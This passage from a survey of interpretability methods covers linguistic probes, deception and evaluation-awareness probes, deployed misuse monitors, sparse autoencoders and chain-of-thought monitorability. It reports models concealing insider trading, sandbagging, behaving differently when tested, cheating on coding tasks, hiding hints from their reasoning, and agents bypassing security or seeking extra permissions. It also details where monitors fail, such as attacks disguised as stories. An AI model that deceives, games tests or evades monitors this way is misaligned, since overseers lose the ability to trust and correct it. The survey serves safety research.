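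Some of the probe's success may come from meaning or word order instead of grammar. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* replaced words in grammatical sentences with nonsense words, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Accuracy fell in every model, and for one probe BERT's lead over the baselines shrank by about half. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that structural probes are more likely to link words that are close together, whether or not the grammar connects them.

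### Which layer holds what

Ian Tenney and colleagues designed probes that receive the activations for one or two stretches of text and predict a label, such as whether "she" and "the doctor" refer to the same person. In *What do you learn from context?* (2019), they compared four models that use context, including ELMo and BERT, against word vectors that ignore it. The four models did much better on grammar but only a little better on tasks about meaning.

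Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick then asked where in BERT each kind of information becomes available. They gave a probe the lowest layer, then the lowest two, and so on, and recorded how much each added layer improved the score. If the score rises from 60% to 80% with layer 1 and to 90% with layer 2, and then stops rising, the average layer, weighted by improvement, is (1 × 20 + 2 × 10) / 30, or about 1.3.

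Parts of speech came first by this measure, followed by the parse tree, who did what to whom, and then which expressions refer to the same thing. *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021) summarizes the pattern as a progression from words to syntax to meaning. Language engineers had long built software that performed these steps in roughly the same order. But the order is an average, and in some sentences BERT's lower-level analysis changed after later layers had computed more of the meaning.

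*Derivational Probing* applied the same kind of measurement to the structural probe. In BERT, links within short phrases tended to appear in lower layers, and links that connect the whole sentence appeared in higher layers.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe can score highly for two reasons that have little to do with what the model does. The classifier may have learned the task from thousands of labelled examples, using the activations only to tell words apart. Or the activations may contain the information without it affecting the model's output. Stanford NLP concedes that a probe shows only whether it can extract something from a model, not whether the model has learned it.

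John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect when a probe learns too much of a task itself. They gave every word a random label, so that "cat" might always count as a verb and "run" as an adjective. No model could have learned these labels from ordinary text, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. With ELMo, a linear probe and a larger one with a hidden layer both scored about 97% on parts of speech. But the larger probe also got more than 90% of the random labels right, far more than the linear one, so its 97% is much weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes.

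In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov measured how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagined sending all the labels to someone who already has the activations. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit if two labels are equally likely, but only about 0.15 if the probe gives the correct one a probability of 0.9. In one version of the method, the probe trains on the labels sent so far and compresses the next batch. If a property is easy to read from the activations, its labels soon take few bits each, so the total, called the description length, is small. For some layers of ELMo, a large probe was only a few points less accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels took several times as many bits.

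Neither test shows whether the model uses the information. Yanai Elazar and colleagues addressed that question in 2021 with amnesic probing, which removes a property and checks whether the model's predictions get worse. If a probe has found a direction w, the experimenter replaces the activation h with

h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) · w

This removes the component of h along w. For example, if h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The experimenter then trains a new probe on the altered activations, removes that probe's direction, and repeats until a linear probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

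Removing information about broad parts of speech from BERT's representations cut its accuracy at predicting words from about 94% to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to about 90%. Probes were over 80% accurate at detecting where phrases begin and end, compared with less than 60% for guessing, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's predictions. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much a model relies on a property. One weakness of amnesic probing is that removing one property can also damage others that overlap with it.

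### Probes for truth and deception

If a probe can detect grammar in activations, it might also detect whether a model represents a statement as true. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small classifiers to distinguish true sentences from false ones using a model's activations, with accuracy between 71% and 83% depending on the model. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann soon found that such probes generalized poorly to sentences containing "not", which suggests that the probes had picked up something other than truth.

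A model can also say something false by mistake, so safety researchers have tried to detect deception directly. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, trained a linear probe on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B using contrasting examples of honest and dishonest answers. They tested it on responses in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation, among other cases. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe detected 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still judged it too weak to be a robust defence. Most experiments like this use prompts that lead models to deceive, so it is hard to know how well the probes would work on deception that arises in other ways.

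The probability a model gives to its own answer is a simpler way to detect factual errors than a probe. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that this confidence score detected errors at least as well as probes did in every model above 410 million parameters. Steering along the probe's direction did not correct the errors in any of the seven models tested. The probe's advantage was that it could flag a likely error before the model had written anything, which would be useful if a medical or legal system had to block an answer in advance.

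### Probes for evaluation awareness

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognizes them and behaves differently. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the report of test results released with the model, describes a search for signs that the model recognized tests without saying so. Anthropic used pairs of prompts that described the same situation, with a phrase such as "this is a test" in one prompt of each pair. It built a probe from the difference in average activations between the prompts with such a phrase and those without.

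Anthropic called the probe "somewhat noisy". Its scores correlated only weakly with a different measure, which uses a model trained to describe activations in words. Based on that measure and what the model wrote, 7.6% of turns in the safety tests showed evaluation awareness, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In most of the clear cases, the model had not mentioned a test. Only seven of about 2,700 turns of real coding work showed such awareness.

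Anthropic had more confidence in cases that both methods flagged. In one of them, the model was playing a shopping assistant on a darknet marketplace when a user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and in its written reasoning it discussed nuclear proliferation without mentioning a test.

To find out whether the representation affected behaviour, Anthropic steered an earlier version of the model away from three related directions. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly in the form of helping with misuse. Steering along random directions had smaller effects. This is reasonable evidence that recognizing a test made the model behave somewhat better.

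The evidence for the next model was less clear. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) compared a combination of three probes with the activation descriptions and with the model's own rating of how likely it was that a conversation was a test. All three measures distinguished tests from real work and rose when a scenario was more suspicious, but the correlations between them were small. When tests were based on real coding sessions, the probes scored them about the same as genuine sessions, while the other two measures scored them much higher.

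Steering also gave weaker results this time. Only one of the three directions both reduced talk of testing and clearly increased misaligned behaviour, and some control directions unrelated to testing changed behaviour by a comparable amount. Anthropic also found signs that one of the probe directions makes the model friendlier and more conversational, so this direction does not isolate evaluation awareness.

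### Probes in deployed monitoring

Probes are attractive for monitoring because the only extra computation is running a small classifier on activations the model has already produced. Having a second large model read everything could double the cost of the service.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A basic linear probe scores every token and takes the average, which fails on long prompts. If ten tokens of an attack score 5 each and 990 tokens of harmless code score −1 each, the average is −0.94 and the prompt looks safe. Taking the highest score instead would catch the attack, but a single high-scoring harmless token could then cause a false alarm, which is more likely in a long prompt.

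As a compromise, the team's chosen probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of those averages.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Attacks disguised by an AI missed | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 14.15% | 8.63% |
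| Selected probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

The overall error weights false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because almost all real traffic is harmless. By that measure, the selected probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The best results came from using both, with the probe classifying the clear cases and passing about 8% of prompts to Flash. Google has since deployed probes in public versions of Gemini. The selected probe still missed over 40% of attacks that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories, and about a quarter of attacks that developed over several turns.

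A probe usually needs a second check because its false alarms can far outnumber its correct ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests include 100 harmful ones. A probe that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones.

Anthropic uses two stages to block cyber misuse of Claude Fable 5. A probe screens all traffic, and a separate language model examines whatever the probe flags. On a benchmark for exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, these safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes the same design. The newer safeguards block much less legitimate defensive work than the first version, but Anthropic still expects them to stop some harmless requests.

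OpenAI described a similar system on October 29, 2026, after AI agents in its research environments bypassed security restrictions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that probes form the first of four layers and that OpenAI tuned them to catch as much as possible, accepting some false alarms. An AI reviewer also checks a random 5% of the activity that the probes pass, which helps reveal what they miss. Activity from OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer.

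A probe that scores well on a fixed set of examples may not raise useful alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a detector that separated its test cases almost perfectly without necessarily identifying the malicious content, and another that could make an agent less successful when a system acted on its warnings. Probes can also go out of date, because updating a model can change the activations they were trained on.

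## Sparse coding: from models of vision to dictionaries of features

A probe can find only a property that someone has already thought of and labelled, whereas a sparse autoencoder searches for features in a model's activations without labels. The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders began in research on animal vision.

Simple cells, which are neurons in the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, respond to edges and bars at a particular place, angle and scale. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked why. They suspected that these cells provide an efficient code for natural scenes, in which a few elements from a large stock are enough to describe any one image. They therefore treated a patch of a photograph, I, as a weighted sum of patterns,

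I ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …

and searched for the patterns φ and weights a that minimize

squared error + λ · (S(a₁) + S(a₂) + S(a₃) + …)

The function S penalizes activity spread over many weights more than activity concentrated in a few. Olshausen and Field tried three versions, with similar results. One of them, the absolute value, is the L1 penalty that later led OpenAI to discover the sentiment neuron.

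Their algorithm found the best weights for each patch, then used gradient descent to adjust the patterns. They gave it patches 16 pixels wide from ten photographs of the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, the 192 patterns, which started out random, had mostly become small, slanted bars and edges at different positions and scales, much like the ones simple cells respond to. Principal component analysis, an alternative method, gave patterns that filled the whole patch and mostly looked nothing like the ones real cells respond to.

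So a preference for few active elements is enough to produce such filters, though this doesn't prove that the cortex follows the same rule. The learned patterns were also less elongated than those of real cells, on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide compared with about twice, and the model did not explain why some cells respond only to movement in one direction. When Olshausen and Field ran the algorithm on artificial images built from known patterns, it recovered those patterns. Researchers can't run that check on a language model because they don't know its true features.

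In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) went on to study codes with more patterns than the input has dimensions, the case that turned out to matter for language models.

### From photographs to words

Signal-processing engineers call this problem dictionary learning, where the dictionary is the stock of patterns. The related field of compressed sensing studies when one can recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter list of measurements. Recovery is often possible if nearly all the original numbers are zero.

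In the 2000s, machine-learning researchers used sparse coding to learn features from unlabelled photographs before training a classifier on a smaller labelled set. This was capabilities research, aimed at better image recognition, and it produced techniques that researchers later reused. For example, Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey built autoencoders that kept only the k strongest activations and set the rest to zero.

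Researchers in natural language processing took up sparse coding well before the safety community did. Saphra and Wiegreffe call it a longstanding interest of the field. From 2015, several groups decomposed word vectors into sparse sums. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "apple", decomposed as 0.22 "mobile & IT", 0.16 "fruit", 0.11 "organism", 0.09 "dessert" and 0.42 "other".

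Yun and colleagues, who included Olshausen, then tried the method on BERT. They objected that probes can reveal only structure that researchers already expect. They learned one dictionary for all 12 layers and looked at the words that activated each element most. At the lowest layer, one element responded to "left" in every sense. By layer 4 it responded mainly to the verb, as in "he left the band", and its activation alone identified the verb about as well as a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. Another element responded to a pattern nobody had thought to probe for, unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)".

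### Superposition

Anthropic came to dictionary learning through superposition, the leading explanation for why so many neurons are hard to interpret. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles.

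They demonstrated it in very small networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) gives the equations:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The input x lists how strongly each feature is present, h is a shorter list, and training adjusts W and b to bring x′ closer to x. With five features and two numbers in h, what the network stored depended on how often the features were active. When they were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

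The reason is easier to see with three features and two neurons. Suppose that a network represents Arabic text (A), DNA sequences (B) and web addresses (C) by directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, one takes the dot product of the activation with its direction and applies a ReLU.

| Features present | Activation | Dot products with A, B, C | After the ReLU |
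|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

DNA and web addresses both set the first neuron to −0.5, so its value alone doesn't distinguish them. The directions separate all three features perfectly when only one is present. With two present, each seems half as strong as it is, and with all three the information disappears. The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the general condition that a network has far fewer active features than neurons at any moment, and far fewer neurons than features overall.

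Superposition has parallels in neuroscience. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that biological neurons also respond to mixtures of features, even though neuroscientists long treated the single neuron as the basic unit.

Superposition may not be the only cause of mixed neurons. Anthropic first hoped to train models without superposition, but found that the neurons stayed mixed even when only one could be active at a time. Training can favour a mixed neuron because it gives a lower loss. For example, a model with one neuron that is either on or off might have to predict the next token in four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds to a single context, the model predicts perfectly there but has to guess among three tokens elsewhere, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If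 it responds to two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. In the sparse version that Anthropic used, an encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths f, and a decoder turns the list back into an activation:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

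x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and b_e and b_d are biases. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

This is Olshausen and Field's objective with the absolute value as S. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making every f smaller and every direction longer.

In the three-feature example, suppose the biases are zero and the encoder and decoder both use the directions A, B and C. For the activation (1, 0), the encoder gives f = (1, 0, 0) and the decoder returns (1, 0), so the loss is just the penalty, λ. Using f = (2, 1, 1) would also rebuild (1, 0) exactly, because B and C add up to (−1, 0), but the penalty would be 4λ. The penalty therefore makes training favor the correct answer, (1, 0, 0), whereas without it both would have zero loss.

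When A and B are both present, the encoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43) instead of (0.5, 0.87), a squared error of 0.25. Olshausen and Field's slower method searches for the best strengths for each input separately, and with a small λ it would find values close to 1. Anthropic still preferred the autoencoder, partly because it could handle billions of activations. The team also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself cannot access.

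The penalty also makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate the strength of features. For example, if a feature's true strength is 1 and λ is 0.2, the loss (1 − f)² + 0.2f is lowest at f = 0.9. One later design avoids this by learning a threshold for each feature, and another by reviving Makhzani and Frey's rule of keeping only the k strongest features. The second became prominent through a 2024 OpenAI paper by a team that included Radford and Sutskever, two of the three people who had found the sentiment neuron.

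### The experiments of 2023

Lee Sharkey and colleagues published early results with sparse autoencoders on a small transformer. Anthropic, which was trying several approaches at the time, credits them with concentrating on this one. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues built on that work in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They said they were motivated by safety concerns, including the risk that future AI systems might deceive people.

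They trained autoencoders on two models from the Pythia family, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They scored each feature with the method OpenAI had used on GPT-2 XL's neurons, in which a language model predicts activations from a written description and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Autoencoder features scored well above single neurons and principal components in the early layers of the smaller model, but the advantage shrank with depth and had nearly vanished by the last layer. Some autoencoder features also scored poorly, with the first five on the list ranging from −0.11 to 0.57.

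"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" also includes causal tests. Removing a feature that responded to apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next. In sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", changing which name the model predicted took fewer edits with features than with principal components.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a smaller model in much more detail, the one-layer Anthropic transformer whose median neuron had scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The team recorded 8 billion activations from its 512-neuron MLP and used them to train autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features, concentrating on one with 4,096. In a large sample, 168 of those features were never active and 292 almost never were, so the team set them aside.

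One feature responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Turning the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic. No neuron responded specifically to Arabic script. The closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. It makes sense for one neuron to represent several languages because a passage is rarely in two at once.

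Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated samples without knowing whether they came from a feature or a neuron. The team drew the samples from the whole range of activation, because many neurons look clear only if one checks just their strongest responses. The median sample from a feature scored 12, compared with 0 for neurons. This gap is very large, but it rests on one rater and 162 features and neurons. Features also did better in an automated test, though by a smaller margin. Given a description of a feature, Claude could identify which tokens the feature made more likely with 74% accuracy, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

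The features might have reflected patterns in the text instead of anything the model had learned. To check, the team shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder. Apart from those that responded to single tokens, the new features made little sense to them.

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model already in public use. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they raised the feature's activation far above its normal range, the model described itself as the bridge.

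### What went wrong

A good dictionary should not depend much on the random numbers that start its training. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random start and matched each feature to its closest counterpart. The median correlation between matches was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons, which they found encouraging. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose got a less encouraging result when they kept the language model the same and changed only the autoencoder's random start. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs.

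The size of the dictionary also changes what it contains. In one of Anthropic's larger dictionaries, more than a hundred features responded mainly to "the", each in a different kind of text. A specific feature can also replace a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for cities might not activate on "Paris" because a separate Paris feature does. An inactive feature therefore doesn't show that the information is absent.

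What the autoencoder fails to rebuild is a separate problem. When Anthropic replaced the MLP's activations with the reconstruction from 4,096 features, the model kept 79% of the benefit that the MLP provides. The largest dictionary raised this to 94.5%. The remaining error can distort experiments. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, recommend leaving the error in place during an edit:

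h′ = h + W_d(f′ − f)

Here h is the original activation and f′ is the edited list of features. An experimenter who replaces h with the decoder's output alone changes the feature and deletes the error at the same time, so they can't tell which change altered the model's behaviour.

The survey also cites a 2026 study by Heap and colleagues that tested autoencoders on randomized models. In several settings, the features from these models got average automated interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models. A high automated score is therefore weak evidence of learned computation. This result doesn't contradict Anthropic's check with shuffled weights, in which people inspected the features themselves.

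Even a readable feature is of limited use if simpler methods work as well. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They trained probes on autoencoder features from Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of up to a million features, and compared them with five standard kinds of probe trained on the ordinary activations. Picking the best of many methods by their test results would have overstated the autoencoders' benefit. The team therefore picked the best method for each task on separate validation data, and measured whether adding the autoencoder probes to the choices improved the results.

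With plenty of data, the practitioner would have chosen the autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and done slightly worse on average. The researchers had expected it to do better when labelled examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong, because a probe that uses a few readable features should be less likely to overfit. They found no average gain in any of these cases. When the test data differed from the training data, for example because the text was in another language, ordinary logistic regression usually did better. One reason was that the autoencoder probes used irrelevant features. For example, a probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature for scientific equipment, and keeping only the feature for living rooms improved it.

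Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025 for detecting harmful intent in prompts. A linear probe on the model's ordinary activations beat probes on autoencoder features, especially on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, and the team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Autoencoder features have done no better at steering in at least one careful comparison. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark that tested steering a Llama model to answer in a chosen language. Steering with a difference of average activations scored 84.5, while the same calculation on autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

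### Finding concepts nobody has named

Defenders of the method reply that these comparisons test it on the wrong task. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are for discovering unknown concepts, and that people who already know what they are looking for should use other methods. Yun and colleagues gave much the same reason in 2021 for preferring dictionaries to probes.

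For example, the dictionary with 512 features for Anthropic's small model had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three. Two of them split the letters from the digits, but the third puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings it responded to and found ordinary text. Probably no one would have built a labelled dataset to test whether a tiny language model distinguishes base64 that encodes text from other base64.

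The reply is reasonable, but success at finding unknown concepts is harder to measure because there are no known answers to check against. The reply also doesn't address all the evidence. Kantamneni and colleagues tried using features to discover mislabelled data and misleading patterns in their datasets, which is closer to exploration, and got the same results with simple methods once they knew what to try. A dictionary may still save a researcher from guessing what to try.

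Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe for a known property, trying ordinary steering directions before training a dictionary, and using an autoencoder when one set of detailed features will serve many questions. The studies they cover from 2026 use autoencoders to trace hidden triggers in sabotaged models, select training data and detect unsupported answers. One of these studies removes features for language identity from a search system so that a query in one language can find documents in another. The transcoder, a variant of the autoencoder that predicts a component's output from its input, helped make attribution graphs possible.

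Anthropic also used a sparse autoencoder in its safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, to study cases where the model took overly aggressive actions such as trying to give itself more permissions. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active during these actions. Suppressing these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because they helped it recognize what it ought to avoid. The researchers used the dictionary to choose which features to examine, but they needed a causal test to find out what those features did.

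Bricken and colleagues write that their decomposition is "not new" and is mathematically the classic dictionary-learning problem. Olshausen and Field, supported by grants from the US National Institute of Mental Health, had supplied the objective while trying to explain the visual cortex. Image-recognition researchers had helped develop autoencoders that could learn sparse features. Interpretability researchers chose to decompose a language model's activations instead of patches of photographs, and superposition gave them a reason to expect that a sparse dictionary existed.

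## Chain of thought: from a way to raise scores to a record that can be read

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. It is in ordinary words, whereas someone has to work out what a sparse autoencoder's features mean. Engineers first had models write out their reasoning because it made their answers more accurate, and being able to read it was a side effect.

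### From scratchpads to reasoning models

In 2021 language models could write fluent text and short programs, but they were bad at tasks with many steps. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained transformers to write the intermediate steps into a "scratchpad" before answering, which greatly improved their results on tasks ranging from adding long numbers to predicting the output of arbitrary programs.

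Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without any training by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. In one of them, reproduced in the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 more cans of 3. The example explains that Roger started with 5 balls, that 2 cans hold 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11, whereas an ordinary example would give only the answer. With eight such examples, Google's largest model, PaLM, improved from about 18% to 57% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A version of GPT-3 trained for these problems had set the previous record, 55%, with a second model checking its answers.

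In 2024 OpenAI began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason in writing. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely. The first of these models, o1, solved 74% of the problems in a selective American mathematics contest with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

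Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* calls the readable notes an added benefit of chain of thought. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a scratchpad moves computation into text that outsiders can check, although a step may not follow from the one before.

### Why the text can reveal the computation

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence before it produces a token. Later tokens can use the activations computed for earlier ones, but each layer can use only what the layers below it produced. A result from the top layer can therefore reach the lower layers only if the model outputs it as text and then processes that text as input.

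Suppose a model has to start with 7, multiply by 3, subtract 5, halve the result and add 9. The table shows what three imaginary models need to write if they can do one, two and four operations per token, respectively.

| Operation | Result | One per token | Two per token | Four per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 3 | 21 | 21 | | |
| Subtract 5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | |
| Halve | 8 | 8 | | |
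| Add 9 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

The first model can't solve the problem without writing 21, 16 and 8 along the way, so its text contains the whole calculation. The second leaves out half the steps. The third writes 17 without showing any steps.

A causal test can check whether a model uses what it writes. If an experimenter changes the 16 to 20, a model that relies on the text should answer 19. If it still answers 17, it has computed the result some other way. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran such tests in 2023, inserting mistakes into chains of thought. The effect on answers varied widely from task to task, and on most tasks larger models relied less on the text.

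So the chain of thought is most informative when the task is hard for the model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites evidence that on hard enough tasks the chain of thought is a necessary part of the computation. Other Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a measure called opaque serial depth, a proxy for how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without writing anything down. In the example, that would be one, two or four operations. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns the measure into a specific procedure.

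This argument applies only to computation that takes many steps. A model must write the 16 if it has no other way to carry that number forward, but the choice to flatter a user or copy an answer may take only a step or two.

### Interpretability or observation of behaviour?

People who count reading a chain of thought as interpretability see changing the 16 to 20 as an intervention on an intermediate state, much like overwriting a neuron. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI add that the text may help explain a model's goals, values and reasons for acting, which interpretability researchers hope to find in activations.

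Others regard reading a chain of thought as observing behaviour, because the reader takes the words in their everyday sense and doesn't examine activations. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this as a complement to mechanistic interpretability, not a replacement.

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Those who describe reading it as observation are right that faithfulness isn't guaranteed, and researchers have to test for it.

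### Hints that go unmentioned

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues used biased prompts to test faithfulness. In one experiment, they rearranged the multiple-choice options in the worked examples so that the correct answer was always "(A)". Models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

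Those models were prompted to write out their reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment on models trained by reinforcement learning to reason. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

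These rates are low enough that a chain of thought with no sign of a hint is poor evidence that the model didn't use one. But copying a hinted answer takes very little computation, so the experiments are weaker evidence about tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. Still, safety researchers often want to know about influences that, like a hint, take little computation. A model planning a long cyberattack probably has to write out much of the plan, but its reason for starting might never appear in the chain of thought.

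### Measuring whether a monitor can use the text

By 2025 many researchers had moved from asking whether the chain of thought is faithful to asking whether it is useful. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called the ability to monitor it a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The paper's contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. They argued that developers can monitor a model's reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave, although some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, as with every other known oversight method. They recommended investing in this monitoring alongside other methods, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

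*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* describes monitorability as fragile because a change in training rewards or an architecture that reasons in activations could make the chain of thought less informative. The paper proposes tracking whether a reader can follow the text (legibility) and whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer (coverage).

A monitor is usually a second language model, and it can be weaker than the one it reads. For example, GPT-4o could detect o3-mini cheating on programming tasks from its chain of thought. In December 2025 OpenAI published a broader set of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They come in three kinds:

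- Some change the model's situation, as the hint experiments do, and check whether the monitor can tell why the behaviour changed.
- Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires one of certain theorems, and check whether the monitor can tell which one the model used.
- The rest measure something about the outcome, such as whether the model cheated, and check whether the monitor can predict it.

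The paper *Monitoring Monitorability* scores each monitor by multiplying the share of true cases it detects by the share of other cases it clears. A monitor that detects 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Monitoring worked less well in some tests, and monitorability was very low in one that checked whether models adjust their judgements to please the user. That fits the argument from computation, since agreeing with someone doesn't take many steps.

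Asking a follow-up question, such as whether the model had meaningfully used a hint, also helped. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning that models wrote before replying, where they disclosed more than in their replies to the user.

OpenAI's explanation is that reinforcement learning treats the chain of thought as a private space, where training does not punish anything written and favours whatever text helps to reach a good answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) takes its name from the idea that reinforcement learning can provide monitorability without extra effort. Over two of OpenAI's large training runs, average monitorability rose at first and then stayed about level. But on science questions with a hint that gave away the answer, the reasoning got shorter during training and monitorability fell.

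OpenAI also trained a family of models of different sizes and compared them at equal ability. In general, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power to run. OpenAI calls this a "monitorability tax", a sacrifice that a developer who cares only about performance has no reason to make.

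### Google's accidental penalty

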